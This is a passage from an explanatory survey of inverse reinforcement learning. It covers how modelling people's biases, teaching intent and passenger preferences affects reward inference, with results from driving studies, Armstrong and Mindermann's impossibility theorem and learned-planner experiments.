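| max | Use a Boltzmann-weighted average over actions | Random mistakes |
| P | Raise each probability to the power n and rescale | Overestimating one's control if n is above 1 |
| P | Multiply by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescale | Optimism if ω is positive, pessimism if negative |
| R | Compress gains and losses, and multiply losses by c | Distorted sense of gains and losses |
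| Sum of R and future value | Shift towards the larger of the two | Caring about the peak of an experience, not its total |
| γ | Lower it | Impatience |
| γ | Count only the next h steps | A short planning horizon |
| γ | Replace it with hyperbolic discounting | Preferences that reverse over time |

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions each. Three states gave rewards, and each reward had four possible values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. Simulated people produced trajectories of 3, 15 or 30 steps, and the learner calculated the exact posterior. The researchers measured the learner's log loss, which is 4.16 before any demonstration if all 64 candidates are equally likely.

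When the learner treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its log loss could be higher than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. In the myopia example, one choice also raises the log loss from 0.69 to 8.05 if the learner assumes a discount of 0.99, but only to 0.74 if it uses the correct discount. In the random MDPs, using the wrong model did far more harm than the differences between biases.

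An inexact model of the demonstrator's bias could still help the learner. In many cases, specifying the kind of bias but not its strength led to a much lower log loss than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Even confusing a short planning horizon with impatience did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

### Why a biased person can reveal more

Given an exact model of a person's bias, the learner could learn more from them than from a rational person. In the random MDPs, this was true with enough data for at least one setting of every kind of error except the distorted sense of gains and losses. With 30 steps, optimism at ω = 3.16 gave the lowest log loss. These results are for the best setting of each error, but many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

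The myopia example shows how this is possible. Suppose the impatient person waits for θ when it is three steps away but takes the reward of 1 when θ is four steps away. If the learner knows that this person halves a reward's value for each step of delay, it can conclude that θ is between 8 and 16. A patient person with a discount of 0.99 would wait both times for any θ above about 1.04, so the learner could not tell from their choices whether θ was 10 or 100. A bias helps when it makes the person's choices depend on a part of the reward that would not affect a rational person's choices.

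Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a 5 × 5 grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewards. A rational person went around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether the smaller reward was worth 0 or 1. A person who planned only five steps ahead went for the smaller reward if it was worth 1, which revealed its value. But a learner that didn't know about the short horizon would overestimate the smaller reward, because it would assume the person had considered the larger one and rejected it.

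In a driving simulation, the driver wanted to merge into the next lane without slowing down. Four candidate rewards differed in how much they penalised deviations from the target speed. The learner knew how many steps ahead the driver planned.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

The log loss for four equally likely rewards is 1.386 before any demonstration, so the driver who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost nothing about its reward. It merged between two cars under all four rewards. The drivers with shorter horizons went off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough to them, so their worse driving gave better evidence of their rewards. A second algorithm, which returns a single estimate of the reward, also recovered the weights more accurately from the drivers with shorter horizons. However, the researchers started its search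 from the true weights, so this test is weak evidence of how well it would work without that advantage.

Chan and colleagues explain the effect with mutual information, which measures how much a person's policy reduces uncertainty about the reward:

I(θ; policy) = H(θ) − H(θ | policy)

Here H(θ) is the uncertainty about θ before seeing the policy, and H(θ | policy) is the uncertainty after seeing it. Suppose one action earns θ, a positive whole number, and the other earns nothing. A rational person takes the first action whatever the value of θ, so the mutual information is zero. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ, so the policy reveals θ exactly.

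That result assumes the learner knows the whole policy. With β = 1, the person makes a mistake 0.67% of the time if θ = 5 and 0.25% of the time if θ = 6, so the learner would need to see many hundreds of choices to tell these values apart.

All the people in these experiments were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that they can't assign a bias to a real person, and that real people have a mixture of biases, some of them still unknown. They also can't check an inferred reward by asking people what they want, since the same biases may affect the answers. The experiments therefore show how much a correct model could help, but not that anyone can build one for a real demonstrator. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they teach robots, but leave it to future studies to test whether this would work.

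## When people do not want the robot to act as they do

A person can perform a task exactly as intended, without slips, false beliefs or an awkward joystick, and still not want a robot to do it the same way. For example, a driver may enjoy accelerating hard out of a bend but dislike it when someone else is driving. Even if IRL recovered this driver's reward perfectly, a car that maximised it would make the driver uncomfortable as a passenger.

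The usual argument from what people do to what they want a robot to do has three premises:

1. The person's act expresses a preference for it over the alternatives.
2. The preference stays the same when another agent acts and the person watches or rides along.
3. The person acted as they would want a robot to act.

Behavioural models cover only the person's own actions, so they cover only the first premise. A designer who gives the inferred reward to a robot also accepts the other two. In the coffee example, the designer accepted them by using the same weight on spills to explain the person's choice and to score the robot's.

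### What people want from a car that drives for them

Driving is a convenient test of whether preferences carry over to another agent, because researchers can record how someone drives and later have them ride in a car that drives the same way. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) did this with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student drove a 9.6-mile course and, in a later session, rode through parts of it in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another student's.

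The students didn't know that one of the styles was theirs. To disguise it, the researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, and smoothed out some of the wobble within the lane. They scored each style on how defensive it was, using measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns.

On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% misidentified their own style. That is only somewhat better than the 75% error rate expected from guessing randomly among four styles. One student said of their own driving that the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

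These mistakes also cast some doubt on the first premise. Someone who doesn't recognise their own following distance may keep it out of habit, without ever having compared it with a longer one. But this is not decisive, because people can have preferences they can't describe.

The study has several limits. Twelve of the 15 students were aged 18 to 24, and the simulator was a projection screen and a steering wheel, with no motion to convey speed. The difference in defensiveness was significant on only two of the four driving tasks. The statistical test treated about 60 choices as independent although the same 15 students made them, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Because the students chose among four styles, the study can't show how much more defensive they would have liked the car to be.

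In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) used a more realistic simulator on a moving platform. They secretly recorded how people steered along a country road, then drove them along the same road using a replay of their own steering and three programmed styles. The 32 people who completed the study gave their own steering 7.06 out of 10 for comfort and gave 8.40 to a passive style that cornered gently and moved aside for oncoming trucks.

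This result doesn't fully separate what people want from how poorly they drove. A replay repeats every wobble a person made in an unfamiliar simulator, and even a style that aimed for the exact middle of the lane scored 7.92.

Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, avoided this problem by letting 14 people adjust the car's driving style while they rode in a simulator. With the settings they chose, the car drove more slowly and smoothly and left larger gaps than they did when they drove themselves. Some of the smoothness may have come from the software rather than the settings.

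Surveys have reached many more people. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian of Florida Atlantic University asked 352 people how they drive and how they would want a self-driving car to drive. They scored the answers from 0 (cautious) to 1 (aggressive). *Analysis of Cross-Cultural Trust and Vehicle Operation Metrics for Self-Driving Cars* (Tolbert and Nojoumian, 2026) reports a similar 2022 survey of 157 people in three countries.

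| Respondents | Own driving | Wanted from the car |
|---|---|---|
| Craig and Nojoumian, women | 0.470 | 0.336 |
| Craig and Nojoumian, men | 0.497 | 0.439 |
| Tolbert and Nojoumian, United States | 0.404 | 0.374 |
| Tolbert and Nojoumian, Germany | 0.454 | 0.346 |
| Tolbert and Nojoumian, Panama | 0.309 | 0.233 |

Every group wanted a car that drove more cautiously than they did, although the gap in the American sample was not significant. In both surveys, people who trusted AI wanted a car that drove about as aggressively as they said they did. Part of the gap may therefore come from distrust of the machine rather than from being a passenger, and it could shrink as people get used to self-driving cars.

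The surveys also partly conflict with Basu's experiment. Her students preferred the driving style they believed was theirs, while the survey respondents wanted a more cautious style than the one they reported. Both surveys rely on people's descriptions of their own driving, and the students' mistakes suggest that such descriptions are unreliable.

### Evidence from real roads

In a test on a German motorway, however, people seemed more comfortable in a car that drove much as they did. Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, recorded how 42 Mercedes-Benz employees drove, then had them ride in a cautious car that drove itself about three quarters of the time, with a trained driver doing the rest. On a comfort scale from −3 to 3, people who drove much like the car rated it 2.26 on average, while those who drove more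 aggressively rated it 1.83.

However, this compares different people in the same car. Aggressive drivers found a very cautious car less comfortable than cautious drivers did, but nobody offered the aggressive drivers a car that copied their own driving, so the result doesn't show that they would have preferred one. They may have wanted a car more cautious than themselves but less cautious than this one.

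Vasile and colleagues also found a possible reason why people want a different driving style as passengers. On a scale from 1 (calm) to 5 (sporty), participants rated their own driving 2.62 but thought a passenger would rate it 2.90. The same bend may feel faster to someone who isn't steering.

Not everyone wants a robot to be more cautious than they are. Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, cite an experiment by Hartwich and colleagues in which people aged 25 to 35 were more comfortable with familiar driving styles, while people aged 65 to 84 preferred a style faster than their own. Peng and colleagues interviewed 27 people over 60 after a ride on public roads in Delft and concluded that automated cars should drive smoothly and cautiously, but they didn't compare the ride with the passengers' own driving.

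The studies give good reason to doubt that people generally want a car to drive the way they do, but they don't provide a fixed correction that a designer could apply to everyone.

### A reward that depends on who is driving

A defender of IRL could reply that these preferences are consistent. Someone who likes a short gap to the car in front when driving and a long one when riding can have a single reward function that takes into account who is driving. Suppose the cost, or negative reward, of leaving a gap of g seconds is

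cost = g + k/g

The first term represents lost time and the second represents unease. The cost is lowest when g = √k. If k is 1 for this person as a driver and 4 as a passenger, they leave a gap of 1 second but want the car to leave 2. A car that copies them gives its passenger a cost of 5, while a gap of 2 seconds would give a cost of 4.

The reply is right about the form of the reward, but it doesn't make the passenger's preference easier to infer. People gave all the demonstrations while driving, so the demonstrations are evidence only about the driver's k. They fit any value of the passenger's k equally well, and more of them would not help. This is another case of reward ambiguity, so the designer has to make an assumption about the passenger's k or get evidence from people while the machine is acting.

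People's corrections are one source of such evidence. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that controls a car's speed and adjusts when the driver presses a pedal. Because people tend to react late and too strongly, the software starts the change earlier and moves the planned speed about halfway towards the driver's, instead of copying the correction.

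In a simulator study with 43 people, satisfaction averaged 3.69 out of 5 with the fixed system and 4.27 with the adaptive one. The share of driving time with an intervention fell from 55% to 23%. Everyone used the fixed system first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The way people correct a robot can still differ from how they want it to act. In an earlier road study, a driver pressed the accelerator four times while the car slowed for two lower speed limits. The driver said afterwards that they would have preferred the car to slow down later and more smoothly. A car that replayed the four bursts of acceleration would not have driven the way they wanted.

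### Showing a task and doing it

People may act differently because they know a robot is learning from them. For example, a tennis coach who deliberately serves in slow motion to show pupils the technique doesn't want them to serve slowly in a match.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) studied this difference in *Showing versus Doing*. They model a teacher as someone who chooses a trajectory ξ according to what an observer would learn from it:

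P(ξ | R) ∝ P(R | ξ)^α

Here P(R | ξ) is the probability the observer would give to the true reward R after seeing ξ, if the observer assumed the person was simply doing the task. A larger α means the teacher favours informative trajectories more strongly. A Boltzmann-rational person, by contrast, favours high-reward trajectories.

The researchers asked people to cross a grid of coloured tiles, where some colours were safe and others cost points. People who were teaching changed their routes to make it clearer which colours were safe, as the model predicted. Standard IRL algorithms also learned better from these demonstrations than from demonstrations by people who were simply doing the task.

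But asking for a demonstration doesn't always change how people act. On their return trip, Vasile's participants were asked to drive the way they would want an automated car to drive. They averaged 0.36 on a scale from 0 (defensive) to 1 (aggressive), not significantly different from their 0.38 on the way out. Yet the automated car averaged 0.18, and after riding in it, 26 of the 42 participants included its style among those they would want.

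Some of the 26 drivers drove much like the car, so this is only weak evidence of a mismatch. But Basu and colleagues suspect that people may be unable to demonstrate the style they want. While performing a manoeuvre, a driver can't easily tell how it would feel to a passenger.

### When acting optimally teaches badly

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) treats teaching as part of the problem. A robot that watches someone get coffee should learn to fetch coffee for that person, not to want coffee for itself. The paper therefore describes a game in which the person and the robot both act and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward's parameter, θ. The person's actions earn reward directly and also influence what the robot does later.

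In one of the paper's examples, the person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person makes either two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, and the robot assumes that the person makes whatever is worth most at that moment.

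| The person makes | Value of those items | The robot then makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 45.08 |

Making two staples is the best choice for someone working alone, but it misleads the robot, which concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. The robot therefore values 90 staples at 67.5 and the mixed batch at only 50. By making one of each instead, the person gives up 0.02 at the start but shows that they value the two items almost equally, and gains about 4 overall. Making one of each is better for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55.

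An expert who always acts optimally can therefore be a poor teacher, even for a robot that interprets every action correctly under its own model. In the paper's simulated navigation task, a robot using standard IRL had lower regret after demonstrations chosen to be informative than after optimal ones.

### When the robot wrongly assumes that someone is teaching

Even if people often teach, a robot that assumes they are teaching can make serious mistakes when they aren't. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that a carpet is forbidden or allowed, and a person walks straight to a door by a route that misses the carpet. If the person is just going to the door, the route is no evidence about the carpet, and the robot should still think there is a 50% chance that the carpet is forbidden.

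A robot that assumes the person is teaching might expect them to step on an allowed carpet 90% of the time to show that it is allowed. If the person is not teaching and happens to walk around the carpet, the robot's belief that it is forbidden rises to 91% after one walk and 99.9% after three.

Milli and Dragan (2019) ask which assumption is safer in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* A literal person acts without trying to teach, and a literal robot makes the best response to such a person. A pedagogic person teaches in the way that works best with the literal robot, and a pedagogic robot makes the best response to that teacher. If U is the reward that the person and the robot share, then

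U(literal person, pedagogic robot) ≤ U(literal person, literal robot) ≤ U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≤ U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot)

By definition, no robot does better with a literal person than the literal robot, and none does better with a pedagogic person than the pedagogic robot. Also by definition, no person does better with a literal robot than the pedagogic person. The best result therefore comes from pairing a pedagogic robot with a pedagogic person, and the worst from pairing a pedagogic robot with a literal person. A literal robot loses less if the designer is wrong about the person.

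The last inequality also assumes that people teach exactly as the model predicts. When Milli and Dragan tested both robots on data from the coloured-tile experiments, the literal robot did better even with people who were trying to teach. Real teachers depart from the model, and the pedagogic robot draws stronger conclusions from details they may not have intended as signals.

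## Whether a person's goals and errors can be learned together

In the examples so far, a designer has had to specify how people behave, including which paths they can take, how they discount the future, and whether they are teaching. An alternative is to collect a lot of data on behaviour and let an algorithm infer both the reward and the planner. The planner is the function that turns a person's reward into a policy, and it includes their errors. If someone always underestimates how long tasks take, the pattern should show up in enough data, and the algorithm could correct for it.

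Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, illustrate the difficulty with a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner. But the student could also have overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

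### Any reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that more data cannot solve this problem by itself. They give the learner every advantage. It knows the transition function and what the person would do in every state, so it has nothing left to observe. It only has to split the person's policy π into a planner p and a reward R such that

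p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner satisfies this equation. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Even complete knowledge of the policy therefore doesn't rule out any reward.

Observing a person in more environments can reduce the ambiguity about goals that remains even when the person acts perfectly, but it doesn't separate their goals from their errors. For example, moving the walls of a maze is informative only if the person responds sensibly to the change, which is already an assumption about how they plan.

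To show how costly this could be, Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. If rewards can take any values between −1 and 1, then for any policy π that the robot follows,

max over R of regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of regret(π′, R)

The right-hand side is half the most that any policy could lose under any reward. The half comes from pairing a reward with its negative. The best policy for one is the worst for the other, so the robot's regrets under the two add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, and at least one of them must be half that gap or more. For example, suppose a robot chooses between two paths, each worth between −1 and 1. Always taking the same path could lose 2, while flipping a coin could lose only 1 on average, and no other rule has a better worst case.

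The bound treats every reward as possible, however strange. In practice, we assume that a person probably doesn't want coffee on the carpet. The learner needs to give strange explanations less weight, and a preference for simple ones looks like a way to do this without assuming anything about people.

### Why a preference for simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A planner that ignores its reward doesn't need a long program. They describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward that fit any policy and are easy to write down.

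Suppose a person in the coffee example minds spills and always takes path B, the dry one. The table lists the intended explanation, the three degenerate pairs and a reversed version of the intended explanation.

| Explanation | Reward | Planner | What a robot maximising this reward does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Penalises delay and spills | Picks the best path | Takes B |
| Indifferent | Zero for everything | Does what the person does, whatever the reward | Has no reason to prefer either path |
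| Greedy | 1 for doing what the person does, otherwise 0 | Picks the highest immediate reward | Takes B, as a copy of the person |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for doing what the person does, otherwise 0 | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Takes A and spills |
| Intended, reversed | Rewards delay and spills | Picks the worst path | Takes A and spills |

All five explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no observation can tell them apart.

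The three degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour. Applying that simplest pair's planner to its reward yields the policy, so the shortest program for the policy can't be much longer than the shortest program for the pair. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs.

How close "almost" is depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if these conversions lengthen a program by at most c. The conversions are short in ordinary languages, but someone could design a language in which the intended pair is written as "0" and everything else is very long. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would exclude this one.

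Penalising slow programs doesn't help much either. The greedy pair looks slow, because its planner must run the person's policy once for every possible action, but the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that the other two pairs can be fast if the planner can read the reward function's code.

These results show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any other, but not that they are simpler than the intended pair. Even a small difference in length can have a large effect. A preference for simplicity usually halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely.

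Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the intended pair is longer because it contains information that the policy doesn't, namely how large each error is in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people wanted would have to state how much of each price was a mistake. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also differ between cultures, and the same person can give a different judgement when asked again.

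This part of the argument is weaker. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that produces it might work by representing a person's goals and errors. The intended pair could then be very complicated and still be the simplest one. The reversed pair is harder to rule out because it needs only two extra minus signs. The intended pair might be simpler by that small amount, but this seems a poor basis for deciding whether someone likes or dislikes spilled coffee.

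| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward fits some planner | Proved |
| No robot policy can guarantee less than half the worst-case regret if every reward is possible | Proved by Everitt and colleagues |
| The three degenerate pairs fit any policy | Proved |
| They are almost as simple as any pair that fits | Proved for c-reasonable languages |
| Reversing both planner and reward barely changes the complexity | Proved for c-reasonable languages |
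| The intended pair is clearly more complex than the simplest ones | Conjecture with informal arguments |

### Why better predictions don't settle the question

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without the theorems. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem, which Christiano considered far from solved, is to use this table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants.

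The usual test of a model, how well it predicts, doesn't apply here. A perfect model of a person would let a robot do exactly what the person does, including the mistakes. To do better, the robot needs a model of the person's errors to determine which behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" and doubts that it would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

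Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks in which people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. Driving from one place to another may be such a task, but designing a city or running a company probably isn't. The exception covers much of what people currently demonstrate to robots, which helps explain why IRL can work in practice despite these results. The argument matters most when people want a machine to make better decisions than they do.

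### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People infer each other's wishes all the time, and often reach the same conclusions. Since the same theorems apply to people, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as a reasonable attempt to achieve them. A learner can't deduce these assumptions from observed behaviour alone, so someone has to build them in.

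Their poker example shows how ordinary such assumptions are. Alice holds a hand that almost certainly beats Bob's, and she calls. She may want to win the money. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confident play may have convinced her that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two rewards are opposites, but calling makes sense under both.

An observer could find the answer by checking whether Alice estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But even an observer who could inspect her brain would have to work out which signals stood for the cards. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would also help, provided the observer assumes that she wants the same thing in both games and is trying to get it.

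It is unclear how many of these assumptions a learner would need. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic case and a pessimistic one. In the optimistic case, the learner needs only a few labelled examples, such as "people are at least weakly rational" or "the anchoring bias, as illustrated in this scenario, is a bias". Once the algorithm has a rough model of what a preference is, it can learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels.

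In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases don't form two natural groups. Armstrong argues that anchoring closely resembles a taste, while racial bias and hindsight bias have little in common with anchoring or with each other. A few labels would then not generalise, and the algorithm would treat a psychology paper as just another thing a person wrote, not as evidence about which behaviours are preferences and which are errors. A more intelligent algorithm would have the same problem, just as a more intelligent image classifier still couldn't resolve ambiguous cases with too few labels.

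### Learning the planner with a neural network

Shah and colleagues tested whether a few explicit assumptions would be enough in practice. They first assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, so that many tasks provide evidence about a single planner. This doesn't exclude the reversed explanation, because a person could consistently pick the worst option. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the researchers know the person's reward in some of the tasks.

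The planner is a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates the repeated calculation that planning algorithms use to find the value of each state. It takes a map and a reward and outputs the probability of each action. The network is differentiable, meaning a computer can calculate how a small change in any input or internal setting would change the output. An algorithm can therefore hold the reward fixed and adjust the planner until it predicts the person's actions, or hold the planner fixed and adjust the reward.

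Algorithm 1 trains the planner on tasks with known rewards, then freezes it and infers the rewards in the remaining tasks. Algorithm 2 uses no known rewards. It first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent and uses that planner to make a first guess at the person's rewards. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together, so the planner starts out rational and moves away from rationality only as the data require.

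The researchers tested both algorithms on random 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards. Of the six simulated demonstrators, one was optimal and one was short-sighted. Two discounted hyperbolically, but only one of them foresaw its own temptation. The last two were wrong about how reliably their moves would take them where they intended, one overconfident and the other underconfident. Each demonstrator also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann formula. Algorithm 1 learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards and inferred the rewards of 1,000 more, while Algorithm 2 received 8,000 tasks with unknown rewards.

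A perfect planner used the inferred rewards, and the table shows how much of the maximum reward it collected. In the last row, an exact calculation that assumes near-optimal behaviour replaces the network.

| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
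| Algorithm 1, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Algorithm 2, no rewards known | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner helped on average, but only because it could handle demonstrators both with and without noise. For those without noise, it did no better than assuming optimality with the same network, even though five of the six were biased. This is probably because a biased demonstrator often still reaches the best square, and locating that square is enough to score well in this task.

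Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximate planner lost more reward than learning the bias gained. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward and Algorithm 1 only 86.9%. Algorithm 2 recovered 86.2% when it adjusted the planner and rewards in turn, and 88.5% when it adjusted them together. The conclusion fits the results for demonstrators without noise but not for noisy ones, where the exact planner's fixed assumption was a much bigger problem than the network's approximations.

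Another test closely matches Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. When the researchers skipped the initial training on an optimal agent and trained the planner and rewards together from scratch, the network predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions in new grids with 72.4% accuracy, better than any other method. But acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. This figure was the same for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the network had learned to predict actions without using the reward, much like the indifferent planner.

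All the demonstrators were simulated, and each kept the same bias in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

### Learning the reward directly from labelled examples

If researchers have tasks with known rewards, they may not need a planner at all. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to go straight from behaviour to reward. For each training task, the network receives some recorded trajectories and a separate set of states labelled with their true rewards. One part, f, condenses the trajectories into a summary of the task. Another part, g, takes that summary and a state s and predicts the reward. Training minimises the average of

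( g(s, f(trajectories)) − R(s) )²

For example, suppose researchers have recordings of 100 people who took path A, the short one that spills coffee. They know that 70 of these people mind spills (w = 3) but wrongly believed the dry path was very long, while the other 30 hardly mind spills (w = 0.5). When the next person takes path A, the method infers an average weight of 2.25 without any theory of why people take that path, so the robot takes the dry path. The Boltzmann learner in the original example would infer an average weight of 0.90 from the same demonstration, and the robot would spill the coffee.

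Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough training tasks, the predicted reward converges to the posterior average of the possible rewards, which Ramachandran and Amir had already shown to be the best one to act on. The method may still not recover the true reward. If 70% of people who behave in a certain way want one thing and 30% want another, unlimited training data won't show which kind of person the robot is watching.

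The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the right answer, that training finds the best possible fit, and that the labelled states cover everywhere the robot might go. Most importantly, it assumes that the people the robot meets later behave like those in the training data. In an office where everyone knows how long the dry path is, the weight of 2.25 would be wrong, and no one could detect the error from the recordings.

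The method did well in experiments with a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. In one test, the demonstrator reached towards the place where an object should go without picking the object up. On a scale where 0 is the object's starting distance from the goal and 1 is the goal itself, robots trained on the inferred reward averaged 0.82. Robots trained on the true reward averaged 0.90, and three standard imitation methods scored zero or less. In a harder test, where demonstrators circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal, performance depended heavily on the number of labels.

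| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching a goal | Picking up and placing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| True reward | | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The datasets range from 8,000 to 12.8 million labels. A simulator produces these with almost no effort, but a person who took five seconds over each label would need about 11 hours for the smallest dataset and nearly 18,000 hours for the largest. With too few labels, the network sometimes predicted high rewards for states unlike those in its training data, and the robot learned to seek out those states.

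Labelling goals instead of states required far less data. With 80 tasks and one goal position for each, the pick-and-place score was 0.76. But this works only if someone can describe the goal in a few numbers. The researchers also gave the robot ready-made policies for reaching each goal.

Schwarzer and colleagues also ran a version of their method on Shah's grids. For every kind of demonstrator, it came close to the maximum and did at least as well as Algorithm 1. Researchers can therefore avoid the approximate planner that limited the 2019 results when they know enough rewards. They still need known rewards because these labels take the place of the normative assumptions. A researcher can assign a goal in a game and record the errors people make, but has to assume that people make similar errors when pursuing their own goals.

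### Demonstrators who are still learning

Recent papers differ in how much they assume about the planner. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) infers the limits of a person's planning instead of the person's goals. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of the reward its own confidence parameter, so the model can represent a person who is careful about spills but careless about speed. The extra parameters can bring back the ambiguity between confidence and the scale of the reward, now for each feature separately, so a person who doesn't care about speed can look the same as one who cares about it but is careless. The robot in that paper also describes in plain language the preferences it has inferred, so the person can correct them.

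*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the planner stays the same. It considers someone who is still learning what they like, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. The algorithm is given the viewer's choices but not how much the viewer enjoys each film.

The weaker of their two models assumes only that the viewer's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The algorithm can learn what to recommend by treating the viewer's last choice as the best one. When the viewer faces the same choice each time, the algorithm's total regret is at most 1 more than the bound on the viewer's own. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee an accurate estimate of the rewards, however many choices it observes. For example, a viewer who ends up watching only thrillers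 may never reveal whether they like comedies almost as much or can't stand them.

The stronger model assumes that the viewer chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of the rewards that become accurate over time. The algorithm can then recover the rewards by counting choices, if it is given β and the sum of all the rewards. The difference in reward between two kinds of film is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their counts, divided by β. If the viewer picks thrillers three times as often as comedies and β is 1, the reward for thrillers is about 1.1 higher.

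## How accurate the model of the demonstrator must be

Labelled examples can make a behavioural model more accurate, but no model of human behaviour is likely to be exactly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) cite evidence that recordings of people differ detectably from data simulated with the standard models. Researchers can therefore rely on gradual improvements to a model to improve the reward only if small errors in the model never cause large errors in the reward.

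Skalse and Abate reached mostly pessimistic conclusions, while Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reached mostly optimistic ones. The two sets of theorems don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions and measure different errors.

### What a learner infers from a wrong model

Skalse and Abate write f for the behavioural model the learner assumes and g for the way the person really behaves. Both are functions that turn a reward into a policy. A person whose true reward is R⋆ follows the policy g(R⋆). With unlimited demonstrations the learner knows this policy exactly, and it looks for a reward that would produce the same policy under its own model:

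f(R_learned) = g(R⋆)

In the coffee example, one person minds spills (w = 3) but takes the dry path only 27% of the time because they wrongly believe it takes 5 units of time. If the learner assumes that the person's beliefs are correct and that β = 1, and considers every possible w, the only solution is w = 0. The learner therefore infers that this person doesn't mind spills at all.

The model f is robust to g if, for any true reward, a learner that assumes f still infers a reward close enough to the true one when the demonstrator actually follows g. Skalse and Abate use two standards of "close enough". Under the weaker standard, the two rewards must have the same best policies. Under the stricter one, they must rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a robot can't carry out the best policy.

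The definition also requires that f would meet the standard if it were correct, and that f can produce every policy that g produces. Without the second requirement, the equation might have no solution, and the result would depend on how a particular algorithm handles data that is impossible under its model.

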